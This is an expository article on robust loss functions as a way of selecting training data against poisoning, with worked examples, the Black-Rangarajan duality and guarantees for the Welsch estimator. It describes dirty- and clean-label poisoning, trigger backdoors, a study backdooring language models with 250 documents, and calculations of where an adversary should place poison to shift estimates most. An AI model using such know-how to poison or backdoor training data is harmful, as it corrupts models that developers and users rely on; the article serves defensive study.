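# Robust loss functions for selecting training data against poisoned examples

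## What are data selection and data poisoning, and why would the loss function matter?

Data selection means deciding which examples a machine-learning model trains on, or how much weight each one gets. Data poisoning is an attack in which an adversary adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns. The loss function, the formula that scores how badly a model fits each example, matters to both because it affects how much each example influences the model. With the usual loss functions, an example that fits badly can have a very large effect. A robust loss grows more slowly as the fit gets worse, which reduces that effect, and if the loss stops growing altogether, the example is effectively removed from the training set. Statisticians developed robust losses for data with ordinary mistakes, and it is harder to say whether they also help against bad examples planted on purpose.

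Poisoning became a practical worry once developers could no longer check their training data by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes the move from datasets of a few thousand carefully chosen examples to datasets of billions of samples crawled from the internet. No real attack on a dataset of this size was known at the time, but attackers had already poisoned smaller systems. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists examples in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed the malware-analysis service VirusTotal slightly varied samples of one ransomware family until it misclassified that family. All of these systems kept learning from new input after release, so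 attackers could poison them by supplying that input.

### Training as a sum of losses

A training example pairs an input with a recorded answer: the features of a house with its sale price, an image with a label, a stretch of text with the word that comes next. For any setting θ of the model's parameters, the loss ℓ(zᵢ; θ) is a number that measures how far the model's prediction falls from the answer recorded in example zᵢ. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

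R(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁; θ) + ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

This average is the empirical risk. Training moves a neural network towards its minimum in small steps, using a standard rule that Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write out in full in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. For each example in a batch, the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that example's loss fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The rule doesn't distinguish clean examples from poisoned ones, so a poisoned example's gradient is averaged in with the rest.

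How strongly an example pulls on the prediction depends on the loss. The residual, r, is the difference between the recorded value and the prediction. Squared loss scores the example as ½r², whose derivative is r, so the pull grows in proportion to the residual, with no upper limit.

The simplest case is estimating a single number. The mean is the value that minimises the sum of squared residuals. Suppose nine instruments read 20 and a tenth reads 1,020. The mean is 120, far from every reading, because the residuals must sum to zero, and nine residuals of −100 cancel one of +900. If the tenth reading were a million, the mean would be about 100,000. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, is 20 in both cases.

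In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, an example's influence on the fit also depends on its inputs. The notes for a *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) split this influence into one factor for the residual and another for the position of the inputs. Squared loss bounds neither factor. A classifier or a language model has no numerical gap to measure, so the example's ordinary loss takes the place of the residual. That loss is near zero when the model gives the recorded answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

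### Discarding, weighting and choosing a subset

Instead of minimising the plain average loss, a developer can give each example its own weight qᵢ and minimise the sum of qᵢ · ℓ(zᵢ; θ). *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a common framework for a scattered literature. It defines weighting as allowing any non-negative weights that sum to one. Selection in the strict sense is the special case where every kept example gets the same weight and every other example gets zero. This includes both filtering and choosing a small subset. A filter removes whatever fails a test and keeps the rest, however large, while a subset method often fixes the size beforehand and looks for the best examples to fill it.

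Discarding data is routine in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from trillions of words. Some filters are crude rules, such as one cited by Xu and colleagues that keeps only documents of between 50 and 100,000 words. Others score documents with a trained model. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages used to train OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, are the top 10% of a larger collection ranked by a quality classifier. A few filters already use the loss. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) filters documents by their perplexity under a small language model. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text and is a direct function of its average loss.

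In pretraining, developers mostly weight whole sources rather than individual documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other material, and the developer of such a mix must decide how much of each to include. Setting one weight per source takes far less work than setting one per document. But as Xu and colleagues point out, these weights cannot isolate a single example within a source, so this form of selection is poorly suited to removing a few poisoned pages from an otherwise good website.

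Small subsets are used mainly in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training stage that adapts a model to particular tasks. The pools of data are smaller there, so scoring every example is practical. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), several selection methods that used 5% of the corpus beat training on all of it. The exception was a small model on a broad knowledge test, where the full corpus already matched the target well and remained competitive.

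These methods favour useful data, which is not always data that a model fits well. DoReMi, a weighting method in the same survey, gives more weight to the sources on which a small model does worst relative to a reference model. A robust loss reduces the influence of data that the model fits badly, so a developer who wants to use both has to balance these opposing effects.

### What poisoners want

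Some attackers try to degrade the whole model. NIST calls this availability poisoning and gives an early example from spam filtering. Attackers put long runs of words from legitimate email into spam messages, and after the filter was trained on those messages, it began to block legitimate mail. Such attacks are usually easy to detect because they lower accuracy on ordinary tests.

A targeted attack changes a model's prediction on one or a few inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the resulting model approves their loan. They also found that, in a dataset of handwritten digits, changing the labels of two training examples out of thousands was enough to make a linear classifier read a particular 0 as a 4.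 Such a change would barely affect overall accuracy.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published case, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class and handled other images normally. Here too, the usual evaluation does not reveal the attack, because the evaluator does not know the trigger.

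An attacker can pursue all of these aims with correctly labeled examples. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates dirty-label attacks, which corrupt the labels, from clean-label attacks, which keep the true label and subtly alter the input. Clean-label attacks can work because a neural network turns each image into an internal list of features and draws its class boundaries in the space of those features. An adversary can alter an image of a dog slightly, so that a person still sees a dog but the network's features for it are close to those of one particular cat. The label "dog" is still correct, but as the network learns to call the altered image a dog, it moves the boundary past that region of feature space, which puts the cat on the dog side.

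Clean-label attacks also match how some training data is collected and labeled. NIST mentions malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a public service but antivirus tools assign the label. Because the adversary can't choose the labels, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

### What the adversary can do

A claim that a defence works means little until we know which adversary it works against. Sosnin and colleagues precisely define an adversary that may modify up to a fixed number of examples, with one limit on how far each input may move and another on how far each label may move. If the input limit is zero, the attack is label flipping, and if the label limit is zero, it is a clean-label attack. In their most general setting, the adversary can replace an example with any point in the permitted range, however far it is from the original.

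An adversary who can replace training examples has more power than one who can only add them, because they can also remove clean examples that would have contradicted the poisoned ones.

An adversary's knowledge matters as much as its access. A white-box adversary knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box adversary knows little or nothing about them, and many cases fall in between. When judging a defence, the most important question is whether the adversary knows about it. An adversary who knows that a developer drops the worst-fitting 5% of examples can build poison that falls in the other 95%. A test that uses only attacks designed before the defence existed does not cover that possibility.

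### Random contamination and an adversary who looks first

The contamination rate, ε, is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned or otherwise corrupted. Even a very small rate can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models of very different sizes, using 250 poisoned documents in each case. How hard the problem is also depends on how the bad examples got into the training set.

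In the classical model, which the statistician Peter Huber described in 1964, contaminated data are draws from a mixture, (1 − ε)F + εH. Each example comes from the clean distribution F with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from some other distribution H. H can be any distribution, but the bad points are drawn from it at random, without seeing the clean examples. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, contrasts this with strong contamination, where the adversary inspects all n clean examples and then replaces any εn of them with anything. Strong contamination is much closer to what people mean by poisoning. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that an adversary who can replace examples can imitate one who can only add or only delete them, so a guarantee against replacement also covers those weaker cases.

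How much an adversary gains by seeing the sample before corrupting it depends on the task. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, for a broad family of corruptions, adversaries who see the sample and adversaries who commit beforehand are equally powerful in a general statistical sense. But *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds sharp separations between them for testing a distribution's mean.

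The standard measure of how much corruption an estimate can survive is its breakdown point, the largest contamination rate at which the estimate cannot be driven arbitrarily far from the truth. The *Short course on robust statistics* defines it for a dataset of n points as the largest m/n for which an adversary who changes m points in any way can shift the estimate by only a bounded amount. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, since changing one point can move it arbitrarily far. The median's is just under one half. With ten readings, changing four cannot move the median arbitrarily far, but changing five can. A mean computed after dropping the lowest and highest fraction α of the values has breakdown point α.

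A high breakdown point only rules out unlimited error. Kamath shows that the median of normally distributed data still shifts by an amount roughly proportional to ε. Collecting more data does not remove error of this size, for the median or any other estimator. A backdoor can also work without causing unlimited error anywhere.

### Does a poisoned example have to fit badly?

Many defences assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones, and NIST describes this as the insight behind cleaning a training set before use. The assumption is reasonable for crude attacks, such as flipping labels. A flipped label contradicts the clean examples around it, so its loss should be high, and a robust loss would reduce its influence on the model without anyone having to find it.

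*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of stealthy attacks whose examples stay statistically similar to clean data. It also recounts an experiment in which neural networks reached zero training error on training sets with completely random labels. By the end of training, a large enough network can therefore have a small loss even on a plainly wrong label.

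Discarding the examples that fit worst can fail even with four data points. Suppose three clean examples are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which a line through the origin fits perfectly with slope 1. If we add one poisoned example at (100, 0), least squares returns a nearly flat line with a slope of about 0.0014. The clean examples now have residuals of about 1, 2 and 3, while the poisoned one has a residual of −0.14, the smallest in magnitude. A developer who discards the worst-fitting example will therefore throw away a clean one. Statisticians call a point with such unusual inputs a leverage point. The poisoned example misses the original line by 100, so its residual depends on the model used to measure it, and the adversary has some control over that model.

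A robust loss acts on examples that fit badly. Does a poisoned example have to be one of them?

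## How does the shape of a loss limit one example's influence?

Let ρ(r) be the loss of an example with residual r. Its derivative, ψ(r) = ρ′(r), is the influence curve, which shows how strongly the example pulls on the fit. For squared loss the curve is the straight line ψ(r) = r, while for a robust loss it levels off or turns back towards zero.

The effect is easiest to follow when the model is a single number m, fitted to the values x₁, …, xₙ. The residuals are xᵢ − m, and at the m with the lowest total loss the pulls cancel:

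ψ(x₁ − m) + ψ(x₂ − m) + … + ψ(xₙ − m) = 0

Dividing an example's pull by its residual gives its weight, w(r) = ψ(r)/r. If we replace each ψ(r) with w(r) · r and solve for m, we get a weighted mean:

m = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Squared loss gives every value a weight of 1. A robust loss gives less weight to values that fit badly, so minimising it amounts to selecting data.

The *influence curve* also measures the effect of a single bad value in a large sample. If a tiny fraction of the data moves to the value x, the estimate shifts at a rate of ψ(x − m) divided by the average of ψ′ over the data, according to the *Short course on robust statistics*. The divisor is the same for every x, so the shape of ψ alone determines which values shift the estimate most. For a small contamination rate ε, the error is roughly ε times this influence, as *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence*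 (2016) explains.

### The main robust losses

The simplest robust loss is the absolute value of the residual. Each example pulls on the fit with the same strength however large its residual is, and minimising the loss gives the median. Huber loss is quadratic for residuals up to a threshold k and linear after that, so an example's pull grows with its residual until it reaches k, then stays constant.

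Among estimators that minimise a sum of losses, Huber's has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, provided that k suits the contamination rate. This result assumes that the clean data follow a normal distribution and that the contamination is symmetric around the same centre. The symmetry assumption may not hold for poisoned data, because a poisoner has no reason to spread bad values evenly on both sides.

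With the other losses in the table, which statisticians call redescending, the pull starts to fall once the residual is large enough. The formulas are for positive residuals; a negative residual of the same size has the same loss and an equal pull in the opposite direction. The constants k and c set the size at which a residual starts to count as large.

| Loss | ρ(r) | ψ(r) | Convex? | Growth for large r | Bounded? | Redescending? |
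|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | ½r² | r | Yes | Quadratic | No | No |
| Absolute | r | 1 | Yes | Linear | No | No |
| Huber | ½r² up to k, then kr − ½k² | r up to k, then k | Yes | Linear | No | No |
| Cauchy | log(1 + r²/(2c²)) | 2r/(r² + 2c²) | No | Logarithmic | No | Yes |
| Geman-McClure | 2r²/(r² + 4c²) | 16c²r/(r² + 4c²)² | No | Levels off | Yes, by 2 | Yes |
| Welsch | 1 − exp(−r²/(2c²)) | (r/c²) · exp(−r²/(2c²)) | No | Levels off | Yes, by 1 | Yes |
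| Tukey biweight | (c²/6)(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) up to c, then c²/6 | r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 | No | Stops at c | Yes, by c²/6 | Yes |
| Truncated squared | ½r² up to c, then ½c² | r up to c, then 0 | No | Stops at c | Yes, by ½c² | Yes, in one jump |

The last two losses give zero weight to any example whose residual exceeds c. The truncated squared loss drops the weight abruptly from 1 to 0 at c, while the biweight's weight, (1 − r²/c²)², falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the residual grows to c.

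Several of these losses are members of a single family. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, defines it with a shape parameter α:

ρ(r) = (|α − 2|/α) · [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1]

Barron's loss becomes squared loss as α approaches 2. At α = 1 it is the Charbonnier loss, a smooth relative of Huber's. It becomes Cauchy loss as α approaches 0, Geman-McClure loss at α = −2, and Welsch loss as α goes to minus infinity. For α between 0 and 2, the loss grows like r^α, so it is sub-linear and redescending when α is below 1. It is bounded when α is below 0. Barron also describes the family as a range of averages, in which α = 2 gives the mean, α = 1 gives something close to the median, and the Welsch limit finds a local mode, where the data are densely packed. *A Power Transform* (2025) connects the same losses differently, by applying one adjustable transformation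 to squared loss.

Barron lets training choose α by turning the loss into a probability distribution. Minimising the original loss over α would always give the lowest value allowed, because lowering α never raises the loss of any example. With the distribution, lowering α reduces the penalty on large residuals but increases it on small ones, so training has to balance the two. However, the distribution exists only when α is at least 0, so this method can choose Cauchy loss (α = 0) but never a bounded loss.

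### Six numbers, one of them poisoned

This example uses five clean values, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and one poisoned value. Without the poisoned value, every loss in the table gives an estimate of 10.0 if its cutoff is reasonable. The estimates below use a Huber threshold of 1 and a biweight cutoff of 2.

| Poison placed at | Mean | Median | Huber | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 10.05 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
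| 11.5 | 10.25 | 10.05 | 10.2 | 10.07 |
| 11.0 | 10.17 | 10.05 | 10.17 | 10.12 |

With the poison at 100, the clean values all lie within 1 of the Huber estimate m, so their pulls add up to 50 − 5m. The poison's pull is capped at 1. Setting 50 − 5m + 1 = 0 gives m = 10.2. Moving the poison to a million doesn't change the estimate, because its pull stays at 1. In terms of weights, the poison at 100 has a residual of 89.8 and therefore a weight of 1/89.8, or about 0.011, which is still enough to raise the estimate above the clean mean of 10.

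Under a redescending loss such as the biweight, a moderate poisoned example does more harm than an extreme one. The biweight gives the poisoned example at 100 no weight, so the estimate is exactly 10.0. If the poisoned example is at 11.5 instead, its residual is about 1.43, which is inside the cutoff, so it keeps a weight of about 0.24 and moves the estimate to 10.07.

An adversary who knows the loss can work out where a poisoned value would shift the estimate most. The estimate settles where the pull of the clean values balances the pull of the poison, so the adversary wants the residual at which ψ peaks. For the biweight, the derivative of ψ is (1 − r²/c²)(1 − 5r²/c²), which first reaches zero at r = c/√5. With a cutoff of 2, that is a residual of 0.89, measured from the estimate after it has moved. The adversary would therefore place the poison at about 11.0, where it shifts the estimate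 by 0.12. This is the largest shift one poison can cause here, compared with 0.2 under Huber loss. A second poison in the same place would roughly double the shift.

Under each redescending loss, a poisoned example has the most influence at a particular residual. That residual is c for Welsch loss, about 1.15c for Geman-McClure loss and about 1.41c for Cauchy loss. For truncated squared loss, it is just inside the cutoff, where the poisoned example still has full weight. A value at that distance may not look suspicious, particularly if the clean data are more spread out than these five numbers.

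### Why sub-linear losses have more than one minimum

All the redescending losses in the table are non-convex, as any redescending loss must be. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so if a convex loss has a positive slope s at some residual, its slope is at least s at every larger residual, and the loss grows at least linearly. A non-constant loss that grows more slowly than that cannot be convex.

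With a sum of convex losses, a search that can't improve the fit by a small step in any direction has found the best fit. Non-convex losses don't guarantee this. In the earlier example, with the poison at 100 and a biweight cutoff of 2, the total loss at m = 10 is about 0.72, nearly all of it from the poison, whose loss is at its ceiling of 0.67. At m = 100 the poison fits perfectly and the five clean values are at their ceilings, for a total of 3.33. This is a much worse fit, but it is still a local minimum, because moving slightly away from 100 raises the poison's loss and leaves the others unchanged.

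The total loss has a flat stretch between the two minima, where all six values are at their ceilings and the total is 4. A search that starts at the ordinary mean, 25, is on this stretch and doesn't move because the slope is zero. One that starts at the median, 10.05, goes straight to 10.0. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing, with Applications to Robust Regression* (2010) describes these estimators as particularly resistant to extreme outliers but dependent on where the computation starts. Barron suggests starting with a convex member of the family and gradually lowering α during the search, which often avoids the false minima.

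Enough poison can also make the false minimum the lowest one. With four poisons at exactly 100, the total loss is still lower at 10 (2.72) than at 100 (3.33). With five, the total at 10 rises to 3.38 and the estimate jumps to 100. There are then as many poisons as clean values, but the total is lower at 100 because the poisons are identical while the clean values vary slightly. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) proves more generally that, for redescending losses, the clean share of the data has to exceed a bound that is somewhat above one half and depends on how well the clean data fit. Underestimating the spread of the clean data reduces the number of poisons needed. With a cutoff of 0.2 instead of 2, two poisons at 100 would be enough.

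### From residuals to class probabilities

For a classifier, the ordinary loss, usually cross-entropy, takes the place of the residual. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to an example's recorded label. The mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction is 2 − 2p, so it never exceeds 2.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compare how strongly cross-entropy and mean absolute error push up p, the probability that the model gives to an example's label. Cross-entropy pushes with strength 1/p, so an example with p = 0.01 counts 100 times as much as one predicted with certainty. Mean absolute error pushes equally on all examples. Generalised cross-entropy, which they propose, is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as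 q goes to 0, and at q = 1 it equals mean absolute error up to a constant factor. At q = 0.7, the example with p = 0.01 counts about four times as much as one predicted with certainty.

This loss is related to the ones in the table, though its formula looks different. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites many robust classification losses as functions of ordinary cross-entropy. If ℓ = −log p, generalised cross-entropy becomes (1 − exp(−qℓ))/q. Welsch loss has exactly this form, with half the squared residual in place of ℓ. Specialists in robotics and in deep learning had arrived at this form separately.

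Generalised cross-entropy has a redescending shape when we measure its pull on the raw score that the network computes for the recorded label before converting scores to probabilities. If p is the probability the network gives that label, cross-entropy pulls on the score with strength 1 − p, which levels off at 1 as p approaches zero, much as Huber's pull levels off. Generalised cross-entropy pulls with strength p^q · (1 − p), which peaks at p = q/(1 + q), or about 0.41 when q = 0.7, and falls to zero as p does. As with the biweight, the most effective poisoned example is therefore one that fits the model poorly, but not extremely poorly.

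Zhang and Sabuncu needed a compromise because training with mean absolute error can be very slow. On clean images from CIFAR-100, a standard dataset with 100 classes, a model trained this way reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven. They also tried a truncated version of their compromise loss, which is constant when p is below a threshold (0.5 in their experiments). An example below the threshold contributes nothing to training, like a value beyond the biweight's cutoff.

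### Losses that tolerate random label noise

Much of the theory of robust classification concerns labels that are wrong by accident. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) call a loss noise-tolerant if the best model for the noisy data has the same error rate on clean data as the best model for the clean data. They prove that a loss is noise-tolerant if it is symmetric, meaning that its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C for every input and every model.

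The proof is short. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η and that every wrong label is equally likely. The average loss on noisy data is then

R_noisy = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · R_clean

The first term is the same for every model, and the factor in front of R_clean is positive as long as η is below (k − 1)/k. The model that minimises the average loss on the noisy labels therefore also minimises it on the clean ones. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. Unlike cross-entropy, mean absolute error is symmetric, because its values over the k possible labels always add up to 2k − 2.

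Ghosh and colleagues replaced 60% of the training labels at random in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test accuracy fell from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, accuracy started at 78.1% with both losses and fell to 30.8% with cross-entropy and 53.3% with mean absolute error, a large drop even for the noise-tolerant loss. The theorem compares the best possible models, which training on a finite dataset may not find. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) shows generalised cross-entropy improving quickly on noisy CIFAR-100 labels, then levelling off or getting worse as the network gradually fits the wrong labels.

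### Convex losses and the Long-Servedio example

Using a convex loss to avoid non-convexity can mean losing tolerance to noise. The best-known result showing this is about boosting, a method that builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple ones. Its loss depends on the margin, which is positive when the vote agrees with the label and negative when it doesn't. The losses of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, two popular boosting methods, are convex and fall towards zero as the margin grows. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves that for every loss of this kind and every rate of random label flips between 0 and one half, there is a simple dataset on which the resulting classifier gets half the examples wrong.

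The dataset has four examples in the plane, all with positive labels. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four correctly. But three of the examples have small first coordinates, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate must give it a large weight to achieve comfortable margins on them. The same weight gives any copy of (1, 0) with a flipped label a very negative margin, where a convex loss is large. Putting more weight on the second coordinate lowers the total loss, because it increases the margin of the example at (γ, 5γ). This tilts the decision boundary so far that both examples at (γ, −γ) are misclassified. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps.

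With a non-convex loss, training can leave the flipped copy misclassified. Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothly Giving up*, use a family of losses that runs from AdaBoost's exponential loss through logistic loss to a bounded, S-shaped one. Over part of its range, the family is equivalent to generalised cross-entropy. They prove that its non-convex members have good solutions to the Long-Servedio problem. Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, also trace AdaBoost's weakness to the lack of an upper limit on a misclassified example's weight, which makes the algorithm keep returning to outliers.

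Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the failure comes from restricting the classifier to a straight boundary rather than from the loss. Long and Servedio had made a similar point, that a classifier free to take any form could keep the loss equally low on all its errors. I think the objection is right about Long and Servedio's example, but it does little to reassure me about neural networks, because a model flexible enough to avoid that failure may also be flexible enough to learn the wrong labels.

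One convex loss does tolerate random label flips. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses the loss 1 − z, where z is the margin, and lets it go below zero without limit. This loss is symmetric, so the flips leave the best classifier unchanged. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a dataset that a straight line separates perfectly. The loss reaches only 50% accuracy on it even without noise, so it tolerates noise there only because noise cannot make the result worse.

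### Random noise and chosen poisons

None of these guarantees covers an adversary who chooses which labels to change. *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) points out that the theory of conventional robust losses assumes label noise that doesn't depend on the input. Random errors are spread across the dataset and differ from one another, so the correct label usually remains the most common one around any given input. An adversary can concentrate the wrong labels around a single input. Suppose ten clean training images closely resemble a particular handwritten 0, and the adversary adds fifteen similar images labelled 4. In a dataset of 60,000, that contaminates only 0.025% of the data, but 15 of the 25 images near that 0 now have the same wrong label.

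Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem for noise rates that vary from input to input, but it requires the wrong labels at each input to be spread evenly over the other classes, which this adversary avoids. The theory doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because they contain no label noise.

The definition of noise tolerance is also weak because it assumes infinite data and a known kind of corruption, while a poisoner corrupts a finite dataset in an unknown way. Talak and colleagues observe that squared loss counts as noise-tolerant in regression if the outliers average out to zero, however large they are. But a single outlier can ruin a squared-loss fit on any finite dataset.

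Non-convex losses also have an advantage when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) shows that, for well-behaved input distributions, training a linear classifier with a non-convex loss keeps its error within a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error. No convex loss can guarantee this. The result covers only label flipping, because the adversary cannot change the inputs.

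### A guarantee for the Welsch estimator

*Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination* (Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane, 2025) gives a guarantee for the Welsch estimator, the linear regression fit that minimises total Welsch loss. The guarantee holds against an adversary who knows the data, the true coefficients and the distributions that produced the data before acting, and who may then change the recorded values of up to o of the n examples by any amount.

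Their method uses two stages to avoid the false minima. It first minimises the sum of absolute residuals, which is a convex problem, and then searches for the Welsch minimum from that solution. They prove that the total Welsch loss is convex in a region around the true coefficients, so a search that starts there cannot get stuck at a false minimum. They also prove that the first stage ends inside this region with high probability.

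With p coefficients and a contamination rate of ε = o/n, the distance from the true coefficients is then at most a constant times

ε^(1 − 1/ℓ) · √log(e/(2ε)) + √(p/n)

plus a small term for bad luck in the sample. The number ℓ describes how heavy the tails of the ordinary noise are. If the noise merely has a finite variance, ℓ is 2 and the first term is about √ε. If large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution, the term is close to ε itself. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

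A further theorem agrees with the six-number example. If every corruption is large enough, the term with ε disappears and the estimator does as well as it would on clean data. The paper presents this as an advantage over Huber loss, which large outliers continue to bias, and in its simulations with 10% of the data corrupted, the Welsch estimator was much less biased. The advantage is weaker against a poisoner, who can choose moderate corruptions, for which only the first bound holds.

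The guarantee also requires the inputs to be clean and well spread, with no extreme values, and the dataset to be large compared with both p and o. The condition on the inputs matters most, because a robust loss limits the effect of a large residual but not that of unusual inputs. In the earlier example of three clean points on a line of slope 1 and the poison at (100, 0), minimising the absolute residuals gives a slope of exactly 0, slightly worse than least squares. A biweight with a cutoff of 0.5 has its lowest total loss at the correct slope, but it also has a local minimum at 0, which is where a search from the absolute-residual solution starts. Hammouda and colleagues can extend their guarantee to corrupted inputs, but only by first using a separate procedure to filter out examples whose inputs look unusual.

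## Why is minimising a robust loss a way of selecting data?

When the model is a single number, minimising a robust loss gives a weighted mean in which badly fitting values count for less. Similarly, for any model trained by minimising a sum of losses, minimising a robust loss gives the same parameters as choosing the parameters and a weight for each example together, with a penalty for reducing an example's weight. The shape of the robust loss determines the penalty.

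### Truncating a loss and dropping examples

Let f be the ordinary loss of one example and u its weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose that dropping the example costs a fixed amount c, and that reducing its weight costs a proportional part of c. The total cost of the example is then

u·f + c(1 − u) = c + u(f − c)

For a given f, this is a straight line in u, so its minimum is at one end. The best weight is 1 when f is below c, which gives a value of f, and 0 when f is above c, which gives a value of c. The minimum is therefore min(f, c), which is the truncated loss.

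Adding this up over the dataset shows that minimising a truncated loss means keeping the examples whose loss is below c and dropping the rest. The resulting model is the one ordinary training would produce on the kept examples alone. Antonante, Tzoumas and colleagues (2020), in *Outlier-Robust Estimation*, write truncated squared loss in this form, with weights that can only be 0 or 1. Allowing weights in between does not change the result, because the best weight is always 0 or 1.

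Suppose the loss is ½r² and c = 2 for the five clean values near 10 and the poisoned value at 100. Keeping the clean values and dropping the poisoned one gives a total of 2.05, with 0.05 from the small misfits and 2 from the dropped value. Keeping only the poisoned value gives a total of 10, and keeping all six values gives about 3,375.

Other penalties give softer selection. Suppose that lowering an example's weight to u costs c(1 − √u)². Dropping the example completely still costs c, but small reductions are now very cheap. Lowering the weight to 0.81 costs 0.01c, compared with 0.19c under the straight-line penalty. To find the best weight, write s for √u and minimise

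s²f + c(1 − s)²

The derivative with respect to s is zero when sf = c(1 − s), so s = c/(c + f). The best weight is therefore u = (c/(c + f))², and substituting it back gives a minimum value of cf/(c + f), which is the Geman-McClure loss up to a constant factor. An example whose loss is c/9 gets a weight of 0.81, one whose loss is c gets 0.25, and one whose loss is 9c gets 0.01.

### The Black-Rangarajan duality

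In *On the Unification of Line Processes, Outlier Rejection, and Robust Statistics*, Black and Rangarajan (1996) proved a general version of this result for computer vision. A program that reconstructs a surface from an image should smooth out noise without blurring sharp edges. Some researchers did this by giving each possible edge a variable that could switch off the smoothing there, while others used robust losses. Black and Rangarajan showed how to convert between the two. They generalised the edge variables to an "outlier process", which gives each measurement a weight u and adds a penalty Φ(u) for lowering it. Minimising the sum of ρ(r) over the parameters is then equivalent to minimising the sum of u·r² + Φ(u) over the parameters and the weights. *The Unified Non-Convex Framework for Robust Causal Inference* (2025) accordingly describes robust estimation as a selection problem.

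The r² makes this formula awkward for classifiers. If cross-entropy replaces the residual, the equivalent problem is a weighted sum of squared cross-entropies, which has no obvious use. Talak and colleagues avoid this by writing the robust loss as a function σ of the ordinary loss f, and call σ a robust loss kernel. The equivalent problem is then to minimise the sum of u·f + Φ(u), so the developer trains on the ordinary loss, whether squared error or cross-entropy, with a weight u on each example.

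A kernel must meet three conditions. Its slope must approach 1 as f approaches zero, so that examples that fit well keep their ordinary loss. The slope must never increase as f grows, and it must eventually approach zero.

The last condition makes σ a concave curve, so it never rises above any of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope u is the line u·f + Φ(u), where Φ(u) is its height at f = 0. At any given f, the lowest tangent is the one that touches the curve there. Minimising u·f + Φ(u) over u therefore gives σ(f), and the best weight is the slope of the kernel, σ′(f). When f is ½r², this weight equals ψ(r)/r. The full duality requires a strictly decreasing slope, which truncated loss doesn't have, but the straight-line argument above covers that case.

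For generalised cross-entropy, the weight is p^q, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.93, and one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.04. Training with this loss is therefore equivalent to training with cross-entropy while continually down-weighting the examples whose labels the model finds unlikely.

A kernel can meet all three conditions without being bounded. Huber loss is unbounded and convex in the residual, but it meets them because its weight for large residuals is k/|r|. Such a loss selects data only in the loose sense, since every example keeps some weight.

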